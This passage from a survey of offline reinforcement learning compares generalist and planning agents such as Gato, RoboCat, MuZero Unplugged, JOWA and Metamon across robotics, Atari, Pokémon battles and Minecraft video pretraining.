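| Assembling parts in Meta-World | All data best, by a smaller margin; text and images harmful |
| Collecting apples in order in DeepMind Lab | Same domain nearly enough for the maximum score; text and images some help |
| Boxing, an Atari game | No benefit; the untrained network seemed to do best |

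The first two results are the best evidence that data from other domains helped, because the model trained on everything beat the one trained only on the same domain. Boxing is the clearest failure, and Reed and colleagues suggest that its screen looks too different from the rest of the data. One game is too few to conclude that Atari skills don't transfer, especially since Kumar and colleagues later found that pretraining with value learning helped across five held-out Atari games.

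In all of Gato's training data for stacking with a robot arm, a red block went onto a blue one. The researchers spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations of a person steering the arm to put a blue block on a green one, using block shapes that were also new to the model. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a cloning model trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%.

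Pretraining clearly helped, but much of the benefit probably came from practice at stacking. In simulated tests on new block shapes, a version of Gato pretrained only on stacking did better overall than the version pretrained on everything. Simulated examples of the blue-on-green task, which made up 10% of the fine-tuning data, also improved the fine-tuned Gato's performance.

All of these gains needed further training. A more flexible agent would learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, as large language models can pick up a task from a few examples. In early tests on new environments, prompting Gato did not clearly improve its performance over no prompt. Reed and colleagues blame the short context, which often holds only a few steps of a demonstration. The prompt could help Gato identify a task it had already learned, but there is no good evidence that Gato could learn a new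 one this way.

### Later versions of the design

JAT, one of three later agents that changed different parts of Gato, is also trained by behavioral cloning on a mixture of tasks, but has less than a sixth as many parameters. It uses two vectors per time step, one for the observation and one for the action, so its context covers 19 times as many steps in Atari. It also replaces the prompt with the latest reward. JAT's code, data and trained model are public, unlike Gato's.

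RoboCat (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), developed at DeepMind, keeps Gato's network, size and context length but works only with robot arms. An image of the finished task replaces the demonstration. In training, this can be the last image of the same episode, so even a failed attempt correctly shows how to reach the state it ended in. This is the same idea as return conditioning, with an image in place of a score.

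The Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA) departs further from the original. In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on text and images. They trained it to imitate 2.2 million successful trajectories, then trained it further on some of the tasks with online reinforcement learning. GEA receives each task as a written instruction.

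JAT and GEA share three domains with Gato:

| Domain | Gato | JAT | GEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 87.0 | 62.8 | 94.7 |
| BabyAI | 93.2 | 86.2 | 91.1 |
| Atari | 30.9 | 31.1 | 32.7 |

These numbers are only roughly comparable. JAT learned from different specialists, so its 100% represents a different level of play. GEA's results in Meta-World and BabyAI are success rates, while Gato's are percentages of the expert's return. GEA also played BabyAI from images and had about a hundredth as many demonstrations as Gato. Still, neither a longer context nor a larger pretrained model clearly improved results on Atari, where all three agents learned only by imitation. Szot and colleagues list Multi-Game Decision Transformer at 85% on Atari, well above GEA.

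JAT and RoboCat also changed what the network predicts. Gallouédec and colleagues added the next observation to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$$

On six tasks, a weight of κ = 0.005 raised the average score from 94.5% to 99.1% of the expert's, while κ = 0.5 hurt performance. Chen and colleagues had found no such benefit in Decision Transformer, so the benefit may depend on the tasks and the weight. RoboCat also benefited from predicting image tokens, which it does five steps ahead because adjacent images are nearly identical. Neither agent uses its forecasts to compare actions, so both are still action predictors.

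Training on narrower data gave mixed results on robot arms. After fine-tuning on the same 500 blue-on-green demonstrations, an early version of RoboCat succeeded 88% of the time and Gato 60%, but RoboCat's earlier training had included these block shapes and Gato's had not. On the standard red-on-blue benchmark, the final RoboCat averaged 80% and Gato 78%. RoboCat gives better evidence of transfer between related tasks. A version trained on many more robot tasks outperformed the early version on the tasks both had trained on. The final agent also learned to lift a gear with a new type of arm and a three-fingered hand, succeeding 56% of the time after 500 demonstrations and 86% after 1,000.

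RoboCat also produces some of its own training data. Bousmalis and colleagues fine-tuned it on a new task, let it practise on real robots and added those attempts to the data for the next version. In a test with a smaller network, adding the attempts worked better on all four tasks than adding only the human demonstrations. Each network learned from a fixed dataset, but the process as a whole was not purely offline.

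GEA went further by updating the network as it played. Online reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 60.5% to 82.5% at picking up objects in simulated homes, and from 15.5% to 50.0% at rearranging a house by following instructions. In Procgen, its score rose from 36.1% to 44.0% of the expert's. On tasks it did not practise, its average rose only from 69.5% to 70.5%.

Szot and colleagues also compared online learning with two less demanding alternatives on the picking task, using a 0.5-billion-parameter version. Online learning raised its success rate from 57% to 83%. Cloning 10,000 of its own successes lowered the rate, as did offline value learning on 10,000 of its successes and failures. They suggest that these data lacked variety. The setting also differs from RoboCat's, where the agent's own attempts supplemented only 500 demonstrations per task. GEA had already cloned many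 thousands of successful picks, so it had less to learn from more of them than from trying new actions and seeing the results.

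## Agents that plan, trained on the same kind of records

Unlike Decision Transformer, Multi-Game Decision Transformer and Gato, some agents trained on similar records, and sometimes on the same files, use a learned world model to compare the consequences of different moves.

These agents usually score higher, but searching ahead during play may not be the reason. Most of them also learn values, and learning to predict a game can improve a network even if it never uses the predictions to choose a move. To separate these effects, two research groups switched off the search in agents they had already trained, and scores fell by 5% to 36%, depending on the agent.

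### Trajectory Transformer and beam search

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced Trajectory Transformer, which was developed at Berkeley at the same time as Decision Transformer. It is also a small GPT-type network, but it learns to predict the states and rewards in the record as well as the actions. The program assigns each sensor reading and motor command to a bin, and the network predicts one bin at a time.

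Trajectory Transformer's network also predicts the return-to-go, after the action and its reward, as a forecast of what that action will lead to. Decision Transformer instead receives the return-to-go before the action, as an instruction.

The program chooses an action using beam search, a method also used to generate text with language models. Beam search extends several partial sequences at once and keeps only the best few. The number kept is called the beam width. Janner and colleagues rank sequences by the sum of the predicted rewards so far and the predicted return afterwards, rather than by probability, as is done for text.

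Suppose the beam width is 2 and the network proposes three strides for a running robot:

| First stride | Predicted reward | Predicted return afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Medium | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Short | 1 | 23 | 24 |

The program drops the long stride and has the network continue the other two. The best continuation of the medium stride earns 2 more points with 21 still to come, bringing its total to 25. The best continuation of the short stride earns 3 more with 24 still to come, bringing its total to 28. If the search stops there, the robot takes the short stride, although the medium one looked better after one step. The program then reads the robot's actual new state and searches again.

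The network proposes actions that resemble the recorded ones, so the search rarely reaches situations that the records don't cover. Janner and colleagues argue that this makes a separate form of pessimism, like CQL's, unnecessary. In a game of chance, the search could still favor an action because of a lucky result, as return conditioning does, because it keeps the best predicted outcomes instead of averaging over all the possible ones.

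On nine D4RL running datasets, Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9, compared with 74.7 for Decision Transformer and 77.6 for CQL. About four-fifths of its lead over Decision Transformer came from the three medium-replay datasets. But a version that rounded numbers into bins of equal width, rather than bins holding equal amounts of data, averaged only 72.6, so the rounding method mattered more than the difference between planning and return conditioning. Planning was also slow, taking up to several seconds per action when the context was long.

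The results are clearer on the AntMaze tasks. Most recorded episodes in these tasks earn no reward, so their returns are a poor guide for the search. Janner and colleagues replaced the predicted returns with action values from the value-learning method IQL.

| Maze dataset | Decision Transformer | IQL | Trajectory Transformer with IQL's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 59.2 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Medium, "play" | 0.0 | 71.2 | 93.3 |
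| Medium, "diverse" | 0.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| Large, "play" | 0.0 | 39.6 | 66.7 |
| Large, "diverse" | 0.0 | 47.5 | 60.0 |
| Average | 11.8 | 63.2 | 84.0 |

Most of the improvement over Decision Transformer came from value learning, which can join parts of different episodes. Searching with the same values added another 21 points on average. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of search at play time, but IQL acts through a separate policy network, so the transformer may account for some of the gain. Each planning score comes from only 15 runs, and on the last large maze the lead over IQL is about one standard error.

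### MuZero Unplugged: tree search on logged Atari games

MuZero is a DeepMind agent that learned Go, chess and Atari games by playing them and planning with a learned model. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021), Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues trained it from records alone and called the result MuZero Unplugged, which uses a separate network for each game.

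The network first turns the recent screens into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Given a hidden state and an action, it predicts the reward and the next hidden state. For any hidden state, it also estimates the future return and gives each action a probability. The search uses only these predictions, so the network doesn't have to predict what the next screen looks like.

The search builds a tree of possible futures from the current position. In each round the program walks down the tree, choosing at every state the action with the highest value of

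$$Q(s,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b n(s,b)}}{1+n(s,a)}$$

Here Q is the average result of the paths explored through that action so far, π is the network's probability for it, n is the number of visits and c is a weight that changes slowly. The second term is large for actions that have a high probability but that the search has rarely tried. When the program reaches the edge of the tree, it uses the model to add one new state, estimates that state's value and updates the averages along the path, so that most visits gradually go to good actions.

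After this search, an online agent would play the most visited action. Offline training instead uses the search to train the network, through a procedure called Reanalyse. The program searches from a recorded position. If 50 rounds give three actions 35, 10 and 5 visits, it trains the network to assign them probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, regardless of which action the recorded player chose. It trains the value estimate on the next five recorded rewards plus the estimated value of the position after them. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the recorded observations and actions stay the same, but searching the old positions again with a better network can produce better training targets.

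Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero Unplugged on records of 46 Atari games, with 50 million steps of DQN's play for each. On a scale where random play is 0% and the DQN agent that produced the records is 100%, MuZero Unplugged's median score was 265.3%. Cloning with the same network scored 54.0%. MuZero Unplugged matched or beat DQN in 44 of the 46 games.

This figure is not comparable with Multi-Game Decision Transformer's 126%, which is an interquartile mean on a human scale for one network playing 41 games. Raw scores allow a rough comparison with the original Decision Transformer. Schrittwieser and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both trained on 1% of the DQN data and both list the same CQL scores:

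| Game | Decision Transformer, 1% | CQL, 1% | MuZero Unplugged, 1% | MuZero Unplugged, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 76.9 | 61.1 | 251.9 | 485.8 |
| Pong | 17.1 | 19.3 | −16.2 | 15.6 |
| Qbert | 2,216 | 14,012 | 6,953 | 16,818 |
| Seaquest | 1,129 | 779 | 4,964 | 8,556 |

With 1% of the data, MuZero Unplugged scored at least three times as high as Decision Transformer in three games but lost badly in Pong, where random play scores about −21. MuZero Unplugged also used much more computation, because it runs a tree search for every position it trains on.

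Planning also did not make up for what was missing from the records. Trained on all of DQN's data, MuZero Unplugged scored 8,412 points in Seaquest. The same type of agent scored about a million after learning from the same number of frames of its own play. DQN's records contain nothing close to such play, and MuZero Unplugged did not find it by searching a model learned from them.

### What the search adds after training

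Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained several versions of their network and tested different ways of choosing moves with each. The table gives median scores on the DQN scale:

| How the agent chooses a move | Cloning, no model | Cloning, model trained five steps ahead | Trained on search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy's probabilities | 60.6 | 54.0 | 203.2 |
| By the highest estimated value | 92.2 | 159.2 | 239.9 |
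| By tree search | – | 169.7 | 265.3 |

The left column shows that, with no model of the game, choosing actions by learned value instead of by the cloned policy raised the score from 60.6% to 92.2%.

Learning to predict further ahead brought a larger gain. A network trained to predict one step ahead scored 105.0% when it chose moves by value, and one trained to predict five steps scored 159.2%. Both looked only one step ahead when choosing a move, so the improvement must have come from training. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that longer predictions help the network form a better internal description of the game.

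Training on search results helped further. The policy in the right-hand column is an action predictor that picks a move without looking ahead, yet it reached about three-quarters of the full agent's score. It had learned from the results of planning and could reproduce much of the benefit.

Search at play time accounts for the rest. The network trained on search results scored 203.2% with the policy alone, 239.9% when choosing moves by value, and 265.3% with search. The gain over choosing by value is the better measure of deep search, because choosing by value already involves looking one step ahead. The gain over the policy may be larger partly because the policy sampled its moves instead of always taking the most probable one, which could have lowered its score.

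### When looking further ahead hurts

A learned model makes its second prediction from its first, so small errors can grow with every step. An offline agent gets no new play to correct them. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) list compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent problems.

*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this harms MuZero Unplugged. On three small control tasks, a large, deep search performed poorly, and limiting its depth recovered much of the lost performance.

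Their alternative, ROSMO, looks only one step ahead. The network learns to prefer actions according to

$$p(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\hat r+\gamma\,v(\hat s')-v(s)\big)$$

where r̂ and ŝ′ are the predicted reward and next state, and v is the estimated value of a state. An action whose predicted result is 0.7 better than expected gets about twice its previous weight.

ROSMO reached an interquartile mean of 194% on 12 Atari games, compared with 151% for MuZero Unplugged, 83.5% for CQL and 100% for the agent that produced the data. It passed 150% after one hour of training, while MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours. But Liu and colleagues used a scaled-down version of MuZero Unplugged, and ROSMO has an extra training term that keeps it close to the better actions in the records, so the two agents differed in more than search depth.

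Chance made the problem worse. In Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball, Liu and colleagues replaced some of the recorded player's actions with random ones. With no random actions, ROSMO and MuZero Unplugged both scored close to the maximum of 1. With half the actions random, ROSMO still scored 0.92, while MuZero Unplugged averaged 0.40, though its results varied widely between runs. Planning therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle luck. The agent has to represent the different things that might happen, which a deep search through a model that predicts a single future doesn't do.

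### JOWA: one planner for 15 games

MuZero Unplugged and ROSMO train a new network for every game. JOWA, the planning agent that Cheng and colleagues compared with Multi-Game Decision Transformer and scaled Q-learning, uses one network for 15 Atari games. They used a random tenth of the records, which comes to 10 million steps per game and about 6 billion tokens in all.

An image-processing network first compresses each screen into 36 tokens. A transformer reads up to eight steps of screens and actions and learns two jobs together:

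$$\mathcal{L}=0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{world}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$$

The world loss trains the model to predict the tokens of the next screen, the reward and whether the game has ended. The action loss trains value estimates with CQL, using probabilities over 51 possible returns, as scaled Q-learning does. The model uses the same transformer layers for prediction and value estimation.

At play time, JOWA uses beam search over two steps. It considers only the few actions with the highest estimated values and scores each path by

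$$\hat r_0+\gamma\,\hat r_1+\gamma^2\max_a \hat Q(s_2,a)$$

With a beam width of 3, the agent predicts the results of three actions, keeps all three states, and then predicts the results of three more actions from each, for 12 predictions. The two steps cover about an eighth of a second of play, so any longer strategy has to come from the value estimates. Cheng and colleagues present the search mainly as a way to correct errors in those estimates, and that is probably its main effect.

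The table gives human-normalised interquartile means over the 15 games:

| System | Parameters | Without planning | With planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| JOWA | 40 million | 27.1% | 37.1% |
| JOWA | 70 million | 45.1% | 47.6% |
| JOWA | 150 million | 50.8% | 78.9% |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | 200 million | 49.8% | – |
| Scaled Q-learning | 80 million | 42.0% | – |
| Behaviour cloning | 120 million | 32.9% | – |

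The two JOWA columns use the same trained networks and differ only in whether the agent plans by searching during play. Without planning, the largest JOWA scores about the same as Multi-Game Decision Transformer, so nearly all of its lead comes from planning. Planning adds 10 points for the smallest network, 2.5 for the middle one and 28.1 for the largest. This isn't good evidence that larger models benefit more from planning, because the gains don't rise steadily with size and the training runs weren't repeated.

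The size of JOWA's lead also depends on which average is used. Its median score is 45.6% and Multi-Game Decision Transformer's is 39.1%, a gap of 6.5 points instead of 29. JOWA scores higher in 12 of the 15 games, but only by a few points in Seaquest and Space Invaders.

Scores for individual games suggest that planning helps mostly where the network's value estimates are poor. Cheng and colleagues list seven games in which they judged JOWA weak without planning. In Chopper Command, Time Pilot and Zaxxon, it played slightly or much worse than random. Planning raised its Chopper Command score from 806 to 3,813. In Time Pilot, the score rose from 663 to 3,669, just above the 3,568 that random play earns. In Zaxxon, it rose from 13 to 2,163, largely because the planning agent collected a single reward of nearly 5,000 points in 7 of its 16 episodes. In Carnival, where JOWA already played better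 than the human without planning, its score was slightly lower with planning.

Planning produced these gains but slowed play from 10.8 to 1.26 frames per second. The researchers also set the beam width separately for each game, and they stated no rule for why games with the same 18 actions received widths of 3 or 4. If they chose the widths by test score, the results would slightly favour planning.

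The comparison with the other systems is less even than the one between the two JOWA columns. Cheng and colleagues gave every system 1.75 million training updates of 512 examples. Lee and colleagues had trained the original Multi-Game Decision Transformer for 10 million updates of 2,048 examples, about 23 times as many examples. Equal budgets are a reasonable way to compare methods, but these scores don't show how a fully trained Multi-Game Decision Transformer would compare with JOWA. All the systems in this comparison played without the random repeats of the previous action, while MuZero Unplugged played with them.

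A separate experiment tested whether learning to predict the game helps even apart from planning. On six games, with 40 million parameters, removing the world loss lowered the score from 112.3% to 65.9%. But a network trained without that loss has no model to search, so the drop probably reflects the absence of both a training signal and planning. Schrittwieser and colleagues separated the two effects more cleanly by varying how far ahead the model learned to predict while keeping the method of choosing moves fixed.

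Using the world model to generate training data lowered JOWA's score to 46.4%. Jackson and colleagues found similar problems with synthetic play outside simulated locomotion. JOWA's model was good enough for a two-step search, but apparently not for generating longer stretches of play to learn from.

### Learning a new game from four episodes

Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned each system on five held-out games: Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Robotank, Gravitar and Yars' Revenge. They used 5,000 steps per game from the last fifth of DQN's training, or roughly four episodes of good play. On the DQN scale, the interquartile means were:

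| System | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| JOWA, 150 million parameters | 64.7% |
| FICC, 85 million | 57.5% |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer, 200 million | 37.7% |
| Scaled Q-learning, 80 million | 35.5% |
| Behaviour cloning, 120 million | 20.5% |
| JOWA without pretraining | 18.1% |

The last row shows the same network trained only on the new game, a comparison missing from Lee and colleagues' transfer test. It did far worse, so experience of the other 15 games clearly helped. FICC, in second place, also learns to predict how a game responds to actions. That fits the idea that knowledge of game dynamics transfers well, although two systems are not much evidence.

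The test doesn't show how much of this advantage came from planning at play time, because JOWA also used its search during fine-tuning, to extend short recorded stretches by two imagined steps, and Cheng and colleagues report no transfer score with planning turned off. For every system, they kept the version that scored highest during fine-tuning. Choosing versions this way requires playing the new game, so it isn't strictly offline.

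The quality of the few recorded steps mattered about as much as the choice of system. When JOWA learned from 5,000 steps from the first fifth of DQN's training, its score fell to 38.3%, about the same as Multi-Game Decision Transformer's score when it learned from good play.

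## Pokémon battles learned from human replays

Luck can decide a Pokémon battle, much of the opponent's team is hidden, and the opponent is usually a person who adapts. These difficulties are mostly absent from Atari games. Metamon, a project at the University of Texas at Austin, trained transformers on records of human battles and reached roughly the top 10% of active accounts without searching ahead during play. But its strongest networks also learned value functions, so their success doesn't show that return conditioning can cope with chance.

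In the usual one-on-one format, each player brings six Pokémon with up to four moves each. On every turn, both players simultaneously choose to use a move or switch to another Pokémon. Damage varies randomly, and moves can miss. A Pokémon that runs out of health faints, and a player with none left loses. The rules differ between versions of the game, called generations. In the first four, players see an opposing Pokémon only when it enters the battle. From the fifth on, they see the whole opposing team in advance, but not its moves.

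Most competitive play takes place on the website Pokémon Showdown. It estimates each player's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, a figure called GXE. The best players score between 74% and 90%.

### From a spectator's log to a player's view

Showdown saves battles as seen by a spectator, who knows neither team in full. An agent has to learn from what a player knew, which includes that player's own team. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues therefore wrote a program to reconstruct the player's view for *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025).

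The program steps through the log and records every detail that the battle reveals. It fills gaps in one player's team using statistics on the teams people usually bring. In one battle, for example, the Pokémon Piloswine used only Earthquake, so the program filled in three other likely moves from those statistics. It then writes the completed team back into every turn, but limits the opponent's team to what the player had seen by that point. Running the program once for each player turned 475,000 battles into about 950,000 trajectories with 38 million steps in total.

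Wrong guesses distort the records. If the real Piloswine lacked one of the guessed moves, the trajectory falsely shows the player rejecting it. The logs also omit some choices that had no effect, such as an order to a sleeping Pokémon. The researchers filled these in with predictions from a small cloning network, which later complicated their comparison of training methods.

### Inferring the opponent from the battle so far

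At each turn, the network receives 87 words and 48 numbers. They describe the player's own team but only the opposing Pokémon currently on the field. Anything the opponent showed earlier is available only through the network's memory of previous turns. The largest network's context covers up to 128 turns, which is longer than most battles.

Grigsby and colleagues expected the network to learn to identify the opponent's hidden Pokémon and style of play without explicit training in either, because better guesses about the opponent lead to better moves. The network remembers facts well. For example, the agents usually avoid trying to put a second opposing Pokémon to sleep, which wastes a turn under Showdown's rules, although they can only know about the first sleeper by remembering it. A failed self-play experiment, described below, provided evidence that they also form expectations about an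 opponent's style.

### From cloning to value-weighted learning

The researchers compared several training objectives with one formula. For a battle history h and recorded action a, the network minimises

$$-w(h,a)\log\pi(a\mid h)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(h,a')\big]$$

where π is the policy and Q is a learned estimate of the future return. The reward is mostly for winning, with small additions for events such as dealing damage. The weight w depends on the advantage A, which is the value of the recorded action minus the average value of the actions the policy would choose.

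| Objective | Weight w | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1 for every action | 0 |
| Exponential | exp(βA), within fixed limits | 0 |
| Binary | 1 if A is positive, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Binary with value maximisation | 1 if A is positive, otherwise 0 | above 0 |

Suppose a careful move wins 60% of the time from some position, a reckless one wins 20%, and the policy currently chooses each half the time. The average win rate is 40%, so the careful move has an advantage of +20 points and the reckless one −20. If the value estimates are accurate, training with the binary objective copies the careful move even from battles the player lost and ignores the reckless move even from battles the player won. Conditioning on a win would instead credit the reckless move for its lucky wins.

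The last objective also pushes the policy towards any action with a high estimated value, including actions missing from the records, so it carries the same risk of overestimation as ordinary Q-learning.

Grigsby and colleagues trained transformers with 15, 50 and 200 million parameters. At every size, the value-weighted networks did clearly better than the cloning networks against a smaller cloned opponent. The choice of value-weighted objective made little difference. The benefit of larger networks was clearer for cloning than for value-weighted learning.

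Part of cloning's disadvantage came from the filled-in choices. When the researchers replaced them with the predictions of a more accurate network, the 15-million-parameter cloning network outperformed the original 200-million-parameter one. It still trailed the value-weighted networks, which did not benefit from the new labels, apparently because they had already learned to ignore many of the bad old ones. Cleaner records would probably narrow the gap between the two approaches, though this experiment is not evidence that they would close it.

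The value estimates also helped the agents account for later rewards. Each network learned several policies at once, each with a different discount factor, and the policies that gave more weight to distant rewards won more often. During play, the network still predicted actions.

### Adding battles between agents

The researchers trained the next versions on both human battles and battles between their own agents, which they ran on a private copy of Showdown with deliberately unusual teams. They worried that realistic teams would lead a network to predict that human opponents would play like the agents it had trained against. Unusual teams let the network distinguish the two kinds of battle.

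SyntheticRL-V1, a 200-million-parameter network, learned from 3 million trajectories, about two-thirds of them artificial. To test whether the unusual teams mattered, Grigsby and colleagues had it play recent versions of itself with realistic teams, then continued training it on the enlarged dataset. The retrained model beat the original in 59% to 64% of games, depending on the generation, but did not consistently improve against people. The researchers concluded from the replays that it played against people as if they were SyntheticRL-V1.

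The best agent, SyntheticRL-V2, learned from 5 million trajectories, including more battles with unusual teams and 50,000 new human battles. It used the binary objective and estimated values by classification, a technique Farebrother and colleagues tested on Atari. With the more accurate estimates, the binary filter rejected much more of the data. That may have helped, because most of the data now came from agents playing at beginner or intermediate level.

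Like RoboCat's training, this process was not purely offline. The earlier 200-million-parameter value-weighted network is the best test of training on human records alone. Its GXE ranged from 41% to 58% across the four generations, about the level of an intermediate player.

### Results against people

SyntheticRL-V2 played about 600 ranked battles against people on Showdown. It ranked as high as 31st in the world in Generation 1, and Grigsby and colleagues estimate that it was in the top 10% of active accounts in all four generations. Strong players often have several accounts, so the top 10% of accounts is not quite the same as the top 10% of people.

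Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, list GXE scores for this agent and for Kakuna, a Metamon network from December 2025:

| Agent | Gen 1 | Gen 2 | Gen 3 | Gen 4 | Gen 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntheticRL-V2, 200M parameters | 77% | 68% | 64% | 66% | – |
| Kakuna, 142M | 82% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 71% |

In Generation 1, both agents are within the range of the very best human players. Kakuna's 71% in Generation 9 is also a strong result, because that version has many more possible teams and more complicated rules. The two agents scored almost the same in Generations 3 and 4.

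Chance therefore doesn't prevent offline-trained transformers from playing well. Cloning ignores a battle's result, and value weighting averages over good and bad luck, so neither selects for lucky outcomes. However, none of Metamon's 20 main transformers takes a target return as input, so the battles don't directly test return conditioning. The case against naive return conditioning in games of chance still depends on the theory and smaller experiments of Paster and colleagues.

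Metamon's agents sometimes begin to make nonsensical choices in long battles, especially against rare teams or unusual strategies. Grigsby and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors, a familiar weakness of action predictors.

### Foul Play and the 2025 competition

Foul Play, a bot by Patrick Mariglia, takes the opposite approach. It samples likely versions of the opponent's hidden team and searches through possible turns with a simulator of the game's rules, so it does not have to learn how the game works, as MuZero Unplugged does. It looks ten or more turns ahead on promising lines and scores the positions it reaches with a handwritten formula.

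Grigsby and colleagues' agent played 300 battles against Foul Play in each of the first four generations. It won more than half of them in Generations 1 and 2 and about half in Generations 3 and 4. Foul Play had only just added support for these older games, so it may not have been playing at full strength.

The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at NeurIPS 2025, had a different winner in each of its two formats. PA-Agent, a search-free transformer built on Metamon, won the Generation 1 final 50–28. Foul Play qualified eighth in that format but finished first in the Generation 9 qualifying rounds. It then beat PA-Agent in a close semi-final and won the final 50–14 against another learned agent.

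Neither approach is better in every version of the game. A plausible reason is that battles in Generation 1 tend to be long and reveal the opponent's team slowly, so a search that looks ten turns ahead depends on many guesses and still misses much of the battle. In Generation 9, by contrast, players see the opposing line-up at the start. But the results don't isolate the effect of search, because the entrants also chose their own teams. PA-Agent's developers tested candidate teams against more than 50 line-ups and kept the teams that won over 60% of the time.

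Foul Play also seems to do better than Kakuna against human players in Generation 9, with a reported GXE of over 80% compared with 71%. The two figures come from separate runs on Showdown, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Language models with and without search

Language models have a different advantage, since their training text contains a great deal about Pokémon. *PokeLLMon* (2024) describes an agent that uses a language model to choose each move without searching ahead. It won 48.57% of 105 ranked battles against people in a Generation 8 format. This win rate is weak evidence of human-level play, because Showdown matches players with similar ratings, so all but very weak players tend to win about half their games. Grigsby and colleagues found that the agent was not competitive with Metamon in the longer battles of the first four generations.

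*PokéChamp* (2025) adds a minimax search. The language model suggests moves for both sides and judges the resulting positions, and the program chooses the move with the best worst-case result. In Generation 9, this agent won 76% of its games against the strongest earlier language-model bot. It won 64% when it used Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, and its opponent used the much stronger GPT-4o. The search and the surrounding program therefore mattered more than the choice of model. Its projected rating against people was 1300 to 1500, between the top 30% and the top 10%.

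At the PokéAgent Challenge, all the top entrants used reinforcement learning or tree search instead of language-model reasoning. Time limits explain some of the performance gap, because language-model agents often ran out of time or switched to simpler fallback methods. Karten and colleagues have since added a leaderboard with nearly unlimited thinking time, but in March 2026 they still found specialist agents far ahead. The language models they tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the newest, so the gap may have changed.

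### The same network with search switched off

Foul Play and Metamon differ in almost every respect, so their matches can't show how much search contributes. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison in the official doubles format, where each side has two Pokémon on the field. Its network first learned to imitate human play from 122,804 battles, then improved through 32 rounds of self-play with search. At every decision, the program lists the likely random results of each pair of choices with their probabilities and averages over them, so it doesn't rely on a single lucky outcome.

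Every version with search beat its own network playing alone. Even a simple bot that looked one turn ahead and counted material won 71% of its games against the networks without search. Possible causes of this contrast with Metamon include the small size of Yu's network (5.4 million parameters), the policy's role, which was mainly to suggest moves for the search, and the number of options in doubles, around a hundred per turn instead of nine. This agent depends on search, but a larger action predictor might still play doubles well without it.

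On Showdown, the agent won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches and settled at a GXE of 72% to 74%. More search added little against people. A slower setting won 59.6% of games against the standard one in Yu's own tests, but on Showdown its win rate per game was only 2.9 percentage points higher than the standard setting's, well within random variation.

Chance also made the values harder to learn. The network's value estimates stayed too high early in battles, and neither more training nor deeper search corrected this. Yu suspects that wins and losses are such noisy evidence about early positions that learning their values takes far more games than it would without chance.

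Yu also tested how easily an opponent who knew the agent's strategy could exploit it. Both players choose at the same time, so a predictable player is easy to exploit, as in rock-paper-scissors. The agent therefore looks for an equilibrium, a random mix of moves that gives an opponent as little as possible to exploit. A version that instead used Foul Play's simpler search rule was level with the equilibrium version over 2,048 games. Yu then had each version play a program that could see its strategy and all the hidden information. The program won 83.6% of its games against the simpler version but 49.6% against the equilibrium version.

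## Minecraft and commercial games learned from human play

Pokémon battle logs list the moves that players chose, but most recorded play exists only as video. Minecraft videos do not include the key presses and mouse movements that behaviour cloning needs as training targets. Since 2022, researchers have found ways to recover these actions from video, which has begun to supply the web-scale action data that Gato's developers lacked. Agents trained to imitate this play can explore, fight and gather materials in open-ended games, but they do much worse on tasks that require a long series of correct steps. The agents that got furthest in such tasks were also trained with reinforcement learning, either in the real game or inside a learned model of it.

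### Inferring key presses from Minecraft videos

Minecraft is a good test of long tasks because players have to make tools in a fixed order. Logs become planks, and planks become a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe mines stone for a stone pickaxe, which can dig up iron ore. A furnace turns the ore into ingots for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second, to get a diamond, and the world is different in every game.

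Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained two networks at OpenAI to learn this game from online video. An inverse dynamics model labels the videos with actions, and a policy then learns to play by cloning the labelled videos. The networks differ in which frames o they use to predict the action a at time t:

$$p_{\text{label}}(a_t\mid o_1,\ldots,o_T)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi(a_t\mid o_1,\ldots,o_t)$$

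The labelling network's input is the whole clip, which includes the frames showing an action's effect. If the inventory menu appears in the next frame, the player probably just pressed the key that opens it. The policy has to predict the player's next action from past frames alone, which is much harder.

Contractors played Minecraft while a program recorded their inputs. A labelling network trained on 1,962 hours of this play correctly identified 90.6% of key presses and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a behavioural-cloning network trained on the same play. Baker and colleagues then found 270,000 hours of online video, removed clips with overlays or other game modes, and labelled the remaining 70,000 hours.

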